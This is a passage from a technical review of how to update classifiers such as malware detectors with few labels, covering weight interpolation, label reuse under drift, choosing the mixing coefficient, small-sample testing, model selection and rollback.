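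**The chosen cases are unrepresentative.** In active learning, many strategies for choosing which cases the expert should label pick those the classifier is least certain about. These cases are informative about the boundary between the classes, but not about the rest of the stream. Suppose the classifier is uncertain about 5% of incoming files, and the loss on those files is lowest when some weight shifts by 1, while the loss on the other 95% is lowest when the weight stays the same. If the expert labels only uncertain files, training moves the weight by 1, which looks right when checked against those labels. For the whole stream, if the loss has equal curvature in both groups, the best interpolation coefficient is 0.05. This example is extreme because a real network can use other weights to treat the groups differently, but training on a few labels from one group does little to encourage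 that.

Selection can also miss the files that most need a label. Guldemir and colleagues' system flags a file as unfamiliar if it lies too far from every known malware family. In their test, it flagged 84% of files from eight new families, but only 20% of files from Vobfus, one of the eight. Vobfus often installs malware from two of the known families, and its files resembled files from those families. An expert who examined only flagged files would see few Vobfus samples.

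One remedy is to spend part of the labelling budget on randomly chosen cases. A classifier can be confident and wrong after a change, so Korycki and Krawczyk (2020) add randomness to their selection method in *Instance exploitation for learning temporary concepts from sparsely labeled drifting data streams*.

**A small batch may contain no examples of some classes.** If 6% of apps are malware, 20 randomly chosen apps include no malware 29% of the time. When the batch contains only goodware, the detector can always reduce the loss by assigning those apps a lower malware probability, so no finite weights minimise it. Longer training then pushes the detector further toward calling everything harmless. The same problem occurs with malware families, most of which will be absent from any small batch. Stored old examples can supply the missing classes. The expert can also be required to supply some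 cases of each class, although finding them takes extra work.

### When caution costs more than overfitting

After a sudden change, a cautious update can be worse than a full one. If d is 3 instead of 1, the best coefficient for five labels rises from 0.36 to 0.83. Keeping α = 0.1 then gives an expected squared error of 7.3, compared with 1.8 for accepting the trained weight in full.

Korycki and Krawczyk argue for aggressive updates for similar reasons. When correct answers are temporary and labels are rare, they expect underfitting (barely learning the new pattern) to harm a classifier more than overfitting to a few cases. Their method trains once on each new label, then takes up to 1,000 further training steps on recently labelled cases. It either draws these cases at random from a window of recent labels, with equal chances or favouring newer ones, or repeats only the newest case.

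The test used 14 artificial data streams with built-in drift. The table shows kappa scores with 1% of cases labelled, for a classifier trained by gradient steps and for a decision tree that replaces outdated branches. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Training on each new label | Gradient-trained classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.18 | 0.69 |
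| 100 extra steps, newer labels preferred | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 extra steps, newer labels preferred | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 extra steps, newest label only | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Reusing labels more than tripled the gradient-trained classifier's kappa. The tree gained less, and its performance collapsed when it trained a thousand times on a single case. Sensible reuse helped the tree more during drift than in stable periods.

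Results on 14 real streams followed the same pattern. With 1% of cases labelled, training repeatedly on only the newest label raised the gradient-trained classifier's kappa from 0.12 to 0.29 but lowered the tree's from 0.30 to 0.25. Korycki and Krawczyk then added a second tree, which trained on each label only once, and took predictions from whichever tree had made fewer recent errors. The pair reached a kappa of 0.35, which more than offset the loss from repetition.

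These streams supplied more labels than a malware analyst could. One per cent of an artificial stream is between 5,000 and 12,000 cases, though for the smallest real stream it is only about 93. The researchers also measured performance only on current data, and they wanted the classifier to discard outdated knowledge quickly. They note that a higher learning rate could speed up gradient-based training, but they didn't use one because the approach wouldn't work for other classifiers. Part of the gradient-trained classifier's gain may therefore come from compensating for a learning rate that was too low.

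Reusing labels and averaging weights address different problems. Training repeatedly on five labels brings the weights closer to the optimum for those labels, but the random error in that optimum still has variance σ²/5. An operator could train thoroughly on the few labels and then choose α based on the number of labels and the size of the change. Korycki and Krawczyk did not test that combination.

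### Averaging with five examples per class

*Tripartite Weight-Space Ensemble for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (Lee, Hayat and Yun, 2025) directly tested weight averaging with very few labels in image recognition. The researchers trained a network on 60 classes of photographs with plentiful examples, then added 40 more classes in eight updates. Each update used 25 labelled images, five for each of five new classes. The network kept no old images, only one average feature vector for each old class.

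Their method, Tri-WE, averages only the classification head, the last layer, which holds one set of weights φ for each class. It combines three heads: the original one (φ_base), one carried over from the previous update (φ_prev) and the one in training (φ_new). For the original 60 classes, the merged weights are

φ = (aφ_base + bφ_prev + φ_new) / (a + b + 1)

For classes added in earlier updates, which the original model lacks, they are

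φ = (bφ_prev + φ_new) / (b + 1)

A new class has no old weights, so it uses φ_new alone. The method pulls the head toward both a fixed reference and a moving one. It learns a and b during training, starting both at 1, so the mixing coefficient α starts at 1/3 for the original classes and 1/2 for those added later. In the first update, the previous model is the original one, so b is 0 and α starts at 1/2.

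Tri-WE also differs from the basic procedure in when it merges the heads. It computes the loss with the merged head throughout training, so φ_new learns to work as part of the average. φ_base stays fixed, but φ_prev keeps training on the stored averages of the old classes so that it can adapt to changes in the earlier layers.

A second component, a distillation loss, penalises the network when its features or class scores differ from the previous model's on the same images. Lee and colleagues have only 25 images for this comparison, so they create more by pasting parts of one image into another. The table shows the effect of each component separately, as accuracy in per cent on all classes seen so far. The average includes the starting accuracy of 84.1%.

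| Version | After first update | After eighth update | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 80.6 | 16.7 | 51.6 |
| Distillation only | 79.0 | 56.0 | 67.9 |
| Distillation, averaging with original head | 79.5 | 57.3 | 68.5 |
| Distillation, averaging with previous head | 80.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 |
| Distillation, averaging with both heads | 81.4 | 60.1 | 70.6 |

Distillation accounts for 16.4 points of the 19.1-point rise in average accuracy, and weight averaging adds the other 2.7. Averaging adds 4.1 points to accuracy after the last update. This split depends on the order in which the components are added, because averaging might have prevented much of the same forgetting if it had come first. Lee and colleagues also report 69.1% for Tri-WE without the pasted images, but they describe this version in one place as having no distillation loss and in another as lacking only the extra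 images. The second description fits their other results better, because adding just the class-score part of the loss gave 68.4%. If the 69.1% had come without any distillation, adding that part would have lowered accuracy.

One update on 25 labels did little damage even without protection. After that update, the unprotected network was more accurate than the one with distillation alone. Repeated updates caused its later collapse, so a good result after one small update is a poor guide to accuracy after the eighth.

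Averaging more of the network lowered accuracy. When Lee and colleagues also averaged the last block of the earlier layers, average accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.0%, about the same as with no averaging. It fell to 66.9% when they averaged all four blocks and the head. They explain that a few examples are not enough to decide how to merge many layers, since each block had its own learned coefficients. They did not report a version with one fixed coefficient for the whole network, so the result is stronger evidence against learning many coefficients from 25 labels than against plain weight interpolation.

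The earlier layers needed little change, since average accuracy was still 69.4% with them frozen. A malware detector with two permanent classes might need to change its earlier layers more, because its new labels correct old categories instead of adding new ones.

### Averaging with a thousand images or more

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested whether methods that make image classifiers robust still work with less training data. Their "low-shot" training sets had roughly 1,000 to 30,000 labelled images, many more than an expert could label in a day. They measured accuracy under changed conditions, such as sketches instead of photographs or pictures from other cameras or hospitals. They did not test whether the classifiers forgot earlier training data.

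One of the methods was interpolation between the original and fine-tuned CLIP, introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. The researchers conclude that it was the only method to improve robustness significantly on all three of their datasets. The supporting results differ greatly between datasets.

Before training on any of the labeled ImageNet images, CLIP reached 57.4% accuracy on the altered test sets. Interpolation with α = 0.5 reached 57.9% after training on one image per class and 58.4% with about 13 per class, so the labels added at most one percentage point.

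Interpolation helped more with identifying animals in wildlife camera pictures. On cameras absent from the training data, the original CLIP averaged 16.8% per species. After training on 1,370 images, ordinary fine-tuning reached 19.9% and interpolation 22.9%. With 12,973 images, they reached 23.9% and 31.6%. On cameras that were in the training data, the two methods scored within a point of each other at both training set sizes. Interpolation may not account for the whole advantage on new cameras, because the interpolated model started with a last layer built from CLIP's text descriptions, while the ordinary fine-tuned model learned its last layer from the images.

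The third task was to recognise tumours in tissue images from hospitals absent from the training data. Singh and colleagues chose α from 0, 0.5 and 1 by accuracy on images from the training hospitals. They selected 1, which means using the fine-tuned model without averaging. Across the three training-set sizes, fine-tuned CLIP averaged 87.7% at the new hospitals, compared with 60.0% for the interpolated model at α = 0.5 and 51.6% for original CLIP, which was close to guessing. The interpolated model did worse than picking one of the other two at random for each image, which would have given 69.6%. In the terms of the one-weight model, d was very large, and the old weights were of little use for this task.

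### Ten samples per malware family

Li and colleagues classified changing malware well with few labels and no interpolation. They split each of seven Windows malware families at a point where its code had changed markedly. The task was to assign a file to one of the families or to goodware. They took the first ten files after the change from each of these eight classes, 80 labels in all, and their method then classified 83% of the remaining later files correctly.

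The method requires all the stored earlier files, because it trains three connected networks on them together with the new ones. The first network converts a program into features, using a graph of its blocks of instructions and the jumps between them. The second predicts the class from these features, and the third predicts whether the file came from before or after the change. Training adjusts the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate, which favors features that old and new files share.

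Ten samples per class is more than it sounds. If a family makes up 2% of incoming files, an expert labelling files at random would have to label about 500 to get ten samples of it. The 80 labels in this test were split evenly across classes, so no class was missing. The 83% also covers only files from after the change, so it doesn't show how well the model kept its earlier performance.

In a test closer to daily use, Li and colleagues trained on malware from March to May 2024, added randomly chosen labels from July and tested on August, then repeated the process a month later. With 200 new labels a month, their method matched the 77% to 79% accuracy of networks trained on three quarters of the test month's files. Plain fine-tuning from the older model needed 500 labels to do as well. The comparison networks trained only on that month's files, so their accuracy isn't an upper limit on what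 a model could achieve with those labels.

An operator who cannot keep old files can still add a new family without retraining. Guldemir and colleagues use a network that converts each file into 32 numbers, and they represent a new family by averaging each number over a few labelled samples. The system assigns later files to the family with the nearest averages. The network's weights do not change, so it still converts files as before, but files from an old family can be misassigned to a new family with similar averages. The F1 score averaged 0.85 on families absent from the original training, and rose to 0.94 once enough files had accumulated to retrain the network.

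## Choosing the mixing coefficient and deciding whether to deploy

The best mixing coefficient depends on the size of the true shift and the noise in the labels, and the operator knows neither in advance. The usual approach is to train once, build several merged models and test them. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, used this procedure to adapt CLIP to new tasks:

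1. Train on the new data, starting from θ_old, to get θ_new.
2. Build a merged model for each α on a grid, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
3. Measure each model's accuracy on old cases and on new cases, none of which played a part in training.
4. Choose one model by a stated rule.

Different rules can choose very different models. Suppose the tests give these accuracies, in per cent:

| α | Old cases | New cases | Average |
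|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 87.5 |
| 0.2 | 94.8 | 83.5 | 89.2 |
| 0.4 | 94.2 | 86.0 | 90.1 |
| 0.6 | 93.2 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| 0.8 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| 1 | 89.0 | 88.5 | 88.8 |

An operator who looks only at new cases picks α = 1, although the last step from 0.8 gains 0.2 points on new cases and loses 2.5 on old ones. Ilharco and colleagues maximise the average, which here gives 0.6. If old accuracy may fall by at most one point, the best choice is 0.4. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, state this last rule for a general tolerance ε. Applied to α, it is

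maximise A(θ_α; D_new) subject to A(θ_old; D_old) − A(θ_α; D_old) ≤ ε

where θ_α stands for the merged weights. They used it to choose learning rates and batch sizes for language models, not mixing coefficients. In one case, choosing by new-task accuracy alone would have gained 1.03 points on a test of using software tools and given up 9.27 points on general abilities. The tool test had only 97 questions, so 1.03 points amounts to a single question.

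Schumann and colleagues used a third rule, choosing the merged model with the fewest negative flips among those that matched the accuracy of a model retrained on all the data. For one update that added categories to a voice assistant, they chose α using 500 held-out requests. On 4,000 test requests, the chosen model reached 83.2% accuracy, short of the 83.9% target, though another α on their grid would have met it.

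### What tuning costs

Interpolation is much faster to tune than methods that restrain the weights during training, because those need a new training run for every setting. Schumann and colleagues measured the training time of three such methods. Prior weight decay pulls all the weights toward their old values at each step, Mixout resets a random subset of them to their old values, and EWC applies its importance-weighted penalty. The table gives times as multiples of one plain fine-tuning run.

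| Method | One setting | Ten settings |
|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation | 1 | 1 |
| Prior weight decay | 1.1 | 11 |
| Mixout | 1.6 | 16 |
| EWC | 1.9 | 19 |

EWC's figures exclude the time spent computing its importance scores. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments, varying α after a single run reproduced the trade-offs from stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights or changing the training settings, so the search took less computation without giving a worse choice of models.

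The operator still has to run every candidate on the test files. *αTransfer* (2026) points out that this takes more computation as the model grows, and proposes searching for coefficients on a smaller model instead. For a detector with a few million weights and a single α, eleven rounds of testing are quick, and even ten training runs on 80 labels would be, so the scarce resource is labelled test cases rather than computation.

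### Sampling error in the test

If a model's true accuracy is p, the accuracy measured on n random cases has a standard error of

√( p(1 − p)/n )

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 9 points with 20 labels, 4.5 with 80 and 3 with 200. Most of the differences in the table above are smaller than that.

Comparing two models on the same cases helps, because cases that are hard for both affect both scores equally. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance. Only cases on which exactly one model is right affect the difference. If the updated model is newly right on a share b of cases and newly wrong on a share c, the standard error of the difference is

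√( (b + c − (b − c)²)/n )

Suppose only the updated model is correct on b = 6% of cases and only the old model is correct on c = 4%, a true improvement of two points. With 200 labels, the standard error of the measured improvement is 2.2 points, compared with 4.0 if each model had 80% accuracy and was tested on its own 200 cases. With 20 labels, it is still 7 points. A malware detector has only two classes, so these two models disagree on 10% of files. A random sample of 20 labeled files would include about two on which they disagree, with a 12% chance of including none.

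The operator can find the disagreements without any labels, by running both models on the incoming files, and then ask the expert to label a random selection of those files. This makes 20 labels go much further:

| How the 20 files are chosen | Better model ahead | Tie | Worse model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all files | 46% | 29% | 25% |
| At random from disagreements | 76% | 12% | 13% |

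*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) describes a system that tests each new version of a model before release. If the old and new versions disagree on 10% of predictions, the system needs 2,188 labels to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point with 99.99% reliability. An analyst labeling 80 files a day would take about 27 days. With a tolerance of five points and 95% reliability, the same formula gives about 41 labels, but that tolerance is too wide to confirm a two-point improvement.

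Error bars are unreliable in small tests. If a model gets all 20 cases right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. A Bayesian calculation that starts with every accuracy equally likely gives a 95% interval from 84% to nearly 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian method for paired comparisons too, because the alternatives gave misleading intervals in simulations with few cases.

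Performance on old data is often much easier to measure than performance on new data. Suppose the operator has archived 5,000 labelled old files and the two models disagree on 2% of them. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about 0.2 points, small enough to enforce a one-point limit on the drop. The operator can therefore use the archive to rule out values of α that cause too much forgetting, but a few new labels provide little evidence about which of the remaining values is best. It may be sensible to choose a moderate α in advance and use the new test labels mainly to catch a serious failure.

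### Keeping test labels clean

The labels used for training cannot also be used to choose α. In logistic regression, if θ_new minimises the loss on those labels, the loss keeps falling as α rises from 0 to 1, so a test on the same labels always favours the trained weights, even if every label is wrong.

Holding back 20 of 80 labels leaves 60 for training and gives a weak test. Cross-validation uses every label for both training and scoring. The operator splits the 80 into five groups, trains five times with a different group left out, and scores each α on the group left out of that training run. However, the scored models are each trained on only 64 labels, and their training sets overlap heavily. Alternatively, the operator can score the existing candidates on each new batch of labels before using that batch to train the next candidate. Every label is still used for training, but the update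 reaches users one batch later.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because an operator who sees each result and adjusts the next model accordingly will gradually fit the test cases. Renggli and colleagues calculate how many labels are needed to measure a model's accuracy to within one percentage point at 99.99% reliability. Testing one model takes about 46,000 labels. Testing 32 models takes 63,000 if the developer never sees the results, and 157,000 if the developer learns after each test whether the model passed. Their system counts the tests and signals when the test set must be replaced, after which the developer may train on the old one. An archive that chooses α every week also needs to replace its test set in this way.

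### Selection with two labels per batch

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Test-Time Adaptation* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) studies test-time adaptation, in which a deployed model keeps adjusting to incoming data. Its method, HILTTA, uses very few labels to choose between candidate models. For each batch of images, it adapts the current model without labels in seven ways, each with a different value of a training setting such as the learning rate. A person labels about 3% of the batch (six images out of 200, or two out of 64). HILTTA uses these labels first to choose one of the seven models and then to train it further, so the candidates have not been trained on the labels when they are tested on them.

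The table shows errors in per cent for TENT, an adaptation method that makes the network's predictions more confident. The two datasets contain photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| How HILTTA selects the model | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 43.5 |
| No selection (average of the seven settings) | 73.1 | 27.8 |
| Lowest loss on the labelled images | 90.5 | 21.4 |
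| Also penalise distance from the original model | 66.0 | 17.8 |
| Also average the scores over recent batches | 62.6 | 17.8 |
| Also train on the labels | 58.4 | 15.9 |

On ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes, choosing a candidate using two labels per batch was worse than not adapting at all. The biggest improvement came from adding a second score, the distance between a candidate's predicted probabilities and those of the original model. Li, Su and colleagues rescale each score to between 0 and 1 across the candidates, then add the two. When candidates do equally well on the labels, the combined score favours the one whose predictions have changed least.

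HILTTA took about nine times as long per image as TENT alone on CIFAR-10-C, largely because it trains seven candidates. A grid of merged models would need only one training run.

### How PORTAL chooses

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces PORTAL, which chooses for each batch between the unchanged model and several alternatives. One alternative recalculates the statistics that the network uses to normalise its internal signals. Another averages the predictions for an image and its mirror image. PORTAL finalises every candidate's predictions before it collects any labels, so each label can score all the candidates. It draws its labels from one part of the batch and applies the chosen candidate to the other part.

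PORTAL groups inputs by the pattern of predictions they receive. The estimated accuracy of candidate a is

μ_a = Σ_s w_s π_{s,a}

where w_s is the share of inputs in group s and π_{s,a} is the estimated probability that candidate a is right there. Suppose a merged detector raises an alarm on 6% of files that the deployed one passes, and passes 4% on which the deployed one raises an alarm. The expert labels five files from each group. The merged model is right on four of the first five and three of the second. Starting each group with one imaginary case in favour of each model, the estimated probabilities are 5/7 and 4/7, and the merged model leads by

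0.06 × (5/7 − 2/7) + 0.04 × (4/7 − 3/7) = 0.031

or 3.1 points. Files on which the models agree cancel out. If the expert can label only three more files, the deployed model cannot catch up even if it is right on all three, so PORTAL stops asking. It also stops when the possible gain in accuracy is worth less than the cost of another label. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, PORTAL used 140 labels to reach 59.35% accuracy. A version that continued until it was confident in its choice used 393 labels and reached 59.39%.

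Several of the main experiments used a simpler rule, under which an alternative was deployed only if it made fewer errors than the current model on the labelled inputs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with never using the alternative. VLCS combines photographs from four sources.

| Dataset | Always use the alternative | Use it when the labels favour it |
|---|---|---|
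| PACS | −5.80 | +2.26 |
| VLCS | −11.26 | −0.35 |
| ImageNet-C | +1.41 | +0.59 |

On PACS, three labels per batch turned a harmful alternative into a useful one. The gain was 1.79 points after excluding the labelled images, which were those on which the models' predictions differed most. With randomly chosen images, the gain was 0.94 points. On VLCS, selection avoided nearly all the damage but still did slightly worse than leaving the model alone. On ImageNet-C, the alternative usually helped, and selection lost more than half of the benefit. Testing before deployment therefore helps when updates sometimes do serious harm, but it reduces the gain when they are reliably good.

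A day's worth of labels can still lead to the wrong choice. In another test, Zhang, Li and colleagues compared two candidates on images with altered brightness or heavy compression. After 75 randomly chosen labels, the chance of picking the worse one was still 24% to 39%.

### When more labels make the choice worse

More labels help only if they represent the files that the model will meet. Zhang, Li and colleagues model this with a better candidate whose true advantage is Δ, and labels that shift the measured advantage by a bias b. After m labels, the probability of choosing the worse candidate is

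Φ( −√m (Δ + b)/σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference on one case and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If b is negative and larger in size than Δ, more labels make the wrong choice more certain. For the earlier pair of models, with Δ = 2 points and 10% disagreement, σ is about 0.32:

| Labels | Chance of wrong choice, no bias | Chance of wrong choice, bias of −3 points |
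|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39% | 56% |
| 200 | 19% | 67% |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 92% |

An analyst who labels only the highest-scoring files can easily introduce such a bias. PORTAL's weights w_s correct for labelling too many files from one group, but not for labelling unusual files within a group. Choosing files at random within each group avoids this second problem. If some files are more likely to be chosen than others, the operator can record each file's probability of being chosen and use it to reweight the results.

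Old labels can mislead in the same way. In a simulation, Zhang, Li and colleagues abruptly changed the correct labels while the candidates' predictions stayed the same. PORTAL relied on its accumulated evidence, collected no new labels and fell from 72.2% accuracy to 22.5%. Multiplying past counts by 0.9 before each new batch brought accuracy back to 67.7%.

### Applying these methods to a grid of coefficients

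Neither HILTTA nor PORTAL chose among interpolation coefficients, so we are inferring that they would work for that purpose. Merged models meet PORTAL's main requirement because their predictions are fixed once training ends. They also produce few prediction patterns, where a pattern is the sequence of classes that the models assign to one file. In logistic regression, a file's score changes linearly with α, so its predicted class changes at most once as α rises. Eleven values of α can therefore produce at most 22 patterns, compared with 2,048 for eleven unrelated two-class models. A briefly trained network should behave similarly, though not exactly.

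Neighbouring values of α will be hard to tell apart because the resulting classifiers classify so few files differently. For the same reason, confusing them usually does little harm. The operator could start with three values, such as 0, 0.3 and 1, and use the labels to detect larger differences.

Other methods choose which test examples to label when comparing ready-made classifiers. Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues (2024), in *All models are wrong, some are useful*, cut the labels needed to find the best model by up to 94% compared with the strongest earlier method. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, report savings of more than 70% with a method that uses agreement and disagreement among the candidates. Models merged with different mixing coefficients may differ from one another much less than the models in those studies, so the savings could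 be smaller.

### Deploying and rolling back

A deployment test can end in a pass, a fail or no clear answer. Renggli and colleagues make the user decide in advance how to handle unclear results. Their system can reject every update that has not clearly passed, or accept every update that has not clearly failed. With 20 random test labels and 10% disagreement, the 95% interval extends roughly 14 points either side of the measured difference, so most tests will be inconclusive and the user's advance choice will determine whether the update is deployed. An operator with a large archive can be strict about old accuracy and more lenient about new accuracy, because demanding proof of improvement from 20 labels would block nearly every update.

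The operator can also limit how many predictions change, which requires no labels. If the merged and deployed models disagree on 0.5% of a set of files, negative flips can make up at most 0.5% of the set, and accuracy on the set can fall by at most 0.5 percentage points.

Keeping the old weights makes a bad decision easier to reverse. Schumann and colleagues note that the operator needs to store only the old and new weights to adjust α later, for instance after users complain about new errors. Setting α to 0 restores the old model exactly, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2 undoes part of the update without retraining. For the 10-megabyte malware network, a year of weekly versions takes about half a gigabyte. If the operator records α, the new weights don't need a separate copy because they can be computed from the old and merged weights, apart from rounding: θ_new = θ_old + (θ_merged − θ_old)/α.

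Rollback gets harder once later updates build on a bad one. Restoring the version before the mistake also discards everything learned since. Subtracting only the bad update's change from the current weights would keep the later changes, but those were learned from weights that included the mistake, so the resulting model needs testing again. The damage can also appear late. Zhang, Li and colleagues ran two copies of a model, one that kept an update and one that undid it. The copy that kept the update was 0.23 points more accurate on the current batch but 0.20 points less accurate on the next.

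### When no old data remain

Without old labelled cases, the operator cannot measure forgetting directly. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) tests signals that need only a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task. The best was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same inputs and equals 1 if nothing has changed. Across 48 training runs, a model's CKA with the original model had a rank correlation of 0.96 with how much accuracy it kept on a separate image test.

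How far the weights moved was a weaker guide, with an absolute correlation of 0.84. Among runs with similar accuracy on a set of texture images, the one with the smallest weight change kept 23% of its original accuracy elsewhere, while another kept 86%. Which weights change also matters. Training only the last block of one network moved the weights further than gently training the whole network, but kept 84% of the original accuracy instead of 22%.

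CKA is less useful for choosing α. Similarity to the original model will usually fall as α rises, so ranking by similarity favours the smallest update. CKA also gives no threshold for acceptable forgetting. The operator could use it to compare separate training runs, or to notice an update that changes the network far more than previous ones. Xia's evidence comes from one family of image models and short training runs. In those experiments, averaging at α = 0.5 raised the share of original accuracy kept from 44% to 91%, with 94.5% accuracy on the new task.

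A substitute test set may be a better basis for choosing α. Ilharco and colleagues found that the best coefficient changed little when they measured old performance on a different image dataset, and that choosing α this way reduced combined accuracy only slightly. A malware operator could try a public collection of older, labelled files. Those files would have to resemble the lost data in the ways that affect forgetting, and the operator cannot check this without the original data.

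## Results for a single update

Averaging weights is an old idea in optimisation. Two papers on CLIP, from 2021 and 2022, used it to combine a fine-tuned model with the original, and later studies of text, speech and video models adopted their procedure. Both CLIP papers report large gains with few drawbacks, but they used big models and thousands of labels. Results on other models and tasks are more mixed.

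### Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet

*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* presents WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning). The main experiment fine-tuned all the weights of a large CLIP model on ImageNet's training set of more than a million labelled photographs, then averaged the new weights with the original ones. The tests used ordinary ImageNet photographs and five variants: a new collection of similar photographs; artworks; sketches; objects in varied settings; and photographs that an older network had misclassified. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

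| α | ImageNet | Average of the five altered test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

Plain fine-tuning gained 9.6 points on ImageNet and lost 4.7 on the altered sets. With α = 0.5, the interpolated model gained on both and beat the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. At α = 0.2, it had 69% of the ImageNet improvement, well above the 36% that the quadratic trade-off predicts for loss. The formula can therefore underestimate the gain in accuracy, though this result doesn't refute it, because accuracy and loss don't have to move together.

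The altered sets stand in for old data. They measure how well the model classifies unusual pictures of ImageNet's categories. The paper did not test CLIP on the captioned web pictures it was originally trained on.

The paper recommends α = 0.5 when the operator knows nothing about the task. For two sizes of CLIP, this gave an average accuracy on the altered sets within half a point of the best coefficient's. It worked less well for some other models. At α = 0.5, ImageNet accuracy was 1.9 points lower than after plain fine-tuning for ALIGN, a similar model trained on different data, and 2.5 points lower for a model pretrained on labelled pictures. For BASIC-L, another captioned-picture model, the averaged model scored 83.4% on the altered sets, compared with 76.3% for the fine-tuned model and 84.1% before any fine-tuning.

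Averaging also improved accuracy on the data used for fine-tuning. On ImageNet and six other image datasets, α = 0.5 beat plain fine-tuning by 0.6 to 2.8 points. Fine-tuning directly optimizes for accuracy on those datasets, so the result suggests that some of its changes to the weights were noise.

One of the paper's experiments, closer to an expert's labelling budget, fine-tuned CLIP on one to 50 labelled examples per class from the same seven datasets. With one example per class, the original CLIP beat the fine-tuned model, and averages with a small α did well. With more examples, larger values of α did better. This matches the formula for the best coefficient, in which α\* rises with the number of labels. However, the experiment trained only the last layer and measured accuracy only on the new task, so it did not measure forgetting.

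A separate test used a smaller CLIP model, with all its weights fine-tuned on 16 photographs per ImageNet class (16,000 in total). At α = 0.5, accuracy rose from 68.3% to 72.4% on ImageNet, from 77.6% to 78.5% on artworks and from 48.2% to 49.7% on sketches. A method that learns better text prompts scored lower on all three. The paper does not compare these figures with plain fine-tuning on the same photographs, so the test shows that a modest update was safe but not how much of that safety came from averaging the weights.

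### Teaching CLIP new tasks

Ilharco and colleagues call their version PAINT, for patching with interpolation. They measured old and new performance on different tasks, which is a harder test of forgetting than WiSE-FT's use of the same kinds of object for both. They picked nine tasks on which CLIP did badly, including reading house numbers, recognising traffic signs and sorting satellite images. For each task they fine-tuned a large CLIP model for 2,000 steps, with 128 images per step, and averaged its weights with the original's. They used accuracy on ImageNet to measure old performance.

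Accuracy on the new tasks rose by 15 to 60 percentage points, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point. These updates used full training sets, from 3,384 images for textures to 68,257 for house numbers. Choosing α required several hundred to 5,000 more labelled images from each new task, plus 26,000 from ImageNet. An analyst labelling 80 cases a day would need about 42 days to match the smallest training set.

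PAINT worked better in larger models. Ilharco and colleagues took the best accuracy on each task anywhere along the line between the two models, averaged the two figures, and subtracted the best average that any single merged model reached. For example, if the best accuracy on the line is 76% for ImageNet and 98% for the new task, and the best single model averages 86%, the gap is 87 − 86 = 1 point. This gap shrank as models grew. Fine-tuning also changed larger models less, both in the direction of their weights and in how they represented images, so the two models being merged were more alike.

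Averaging was also less effective in ResNets, an older type of image network, than in transformers of similar size. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that linear averaging worked so well for them because CLIP is a transformer and was originally trained on 400 million captioned pictures. A malware network with 2.4 million weights has neither the transformer design nor training on that scale.

CLIP matches pictures to text descriptions, so it can accept new categories without new outputs. A deployed classifier usually has a fixed list of categories, and Ilharco and colleagues also tested that case. They took three transformers trained only on ImageNet, added ten outputs with zero weights for handwritten digits, fine-tuned every weight on the digits, and averaged the new weights with the original ones. All three models exceeded 99% accuracy on digits and lost less than one percentage point on ImageNet.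 This is encouraging for ordinary classifiers, but the update used 55,000 digits, and these look nothing like ImageNet photographs, whereas new malware has much more in common with the old files.

An update can also affect accuracy on classes it contained no labels for. When the researchers trained CLIP on half of a dataset's classes, its accuracy on the other half rose in all nine datasets, by 0.8 to 19.4 points. The effect was less reliable between related datasets. Seven pairings showed gains, but training on one collection of satellite images lowered accuracy on another by 1.3 points.

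### How averaging compares with gentler training

A method's trade-off curve plots its accuracy on the old task against its accuracy on the new one across many settings. Ilharco and colleagues found that weight averaging gave the same curve as early stopping, penalties on changing the weights and smaller learning rates, so its advantage there was that it took less compute to tune.

WiSE-FT's results were more favourable to averaging. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, no choice of learning rate, training length or penalty matched the best points on the WiSE-FT curve. The only alternative that matched them was a running average of the weights, kept during training. If the running average starts at the original weights and retains a share m of itself at each step, the original weights still have a share of m^T after T steps. The result is exactly a weight interpolation with α = 1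 − m^T, where the trained weights are themselves an average over the run. With m = 0.999 and 700 steps, α is 0.50.

Averaging has a practical advantage even where the curves coincide. In the same paper, it removed most of the damage from a learning rate that was too high. Two learning rates, one ten times the other, led to ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the altered sets differed by as much as 8 points. An operator who tuned the learning rate on new cases alone could easily have picked the harmful one.

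More elaborate methods sometimes beat averaging. In Ilharco and colleagues' comparison, EWC gave slightly better compromises on handwritten digits and one satellite dataset, while averaging did better on photographs of scenes. Estimating EWC's importance scores required the original training data, so the researchers had to use a public reproduction of CLIP. Averaging roughly matched or beat learning without forgetting, a form of distillation, and averaging a model trained with that method improved it further.

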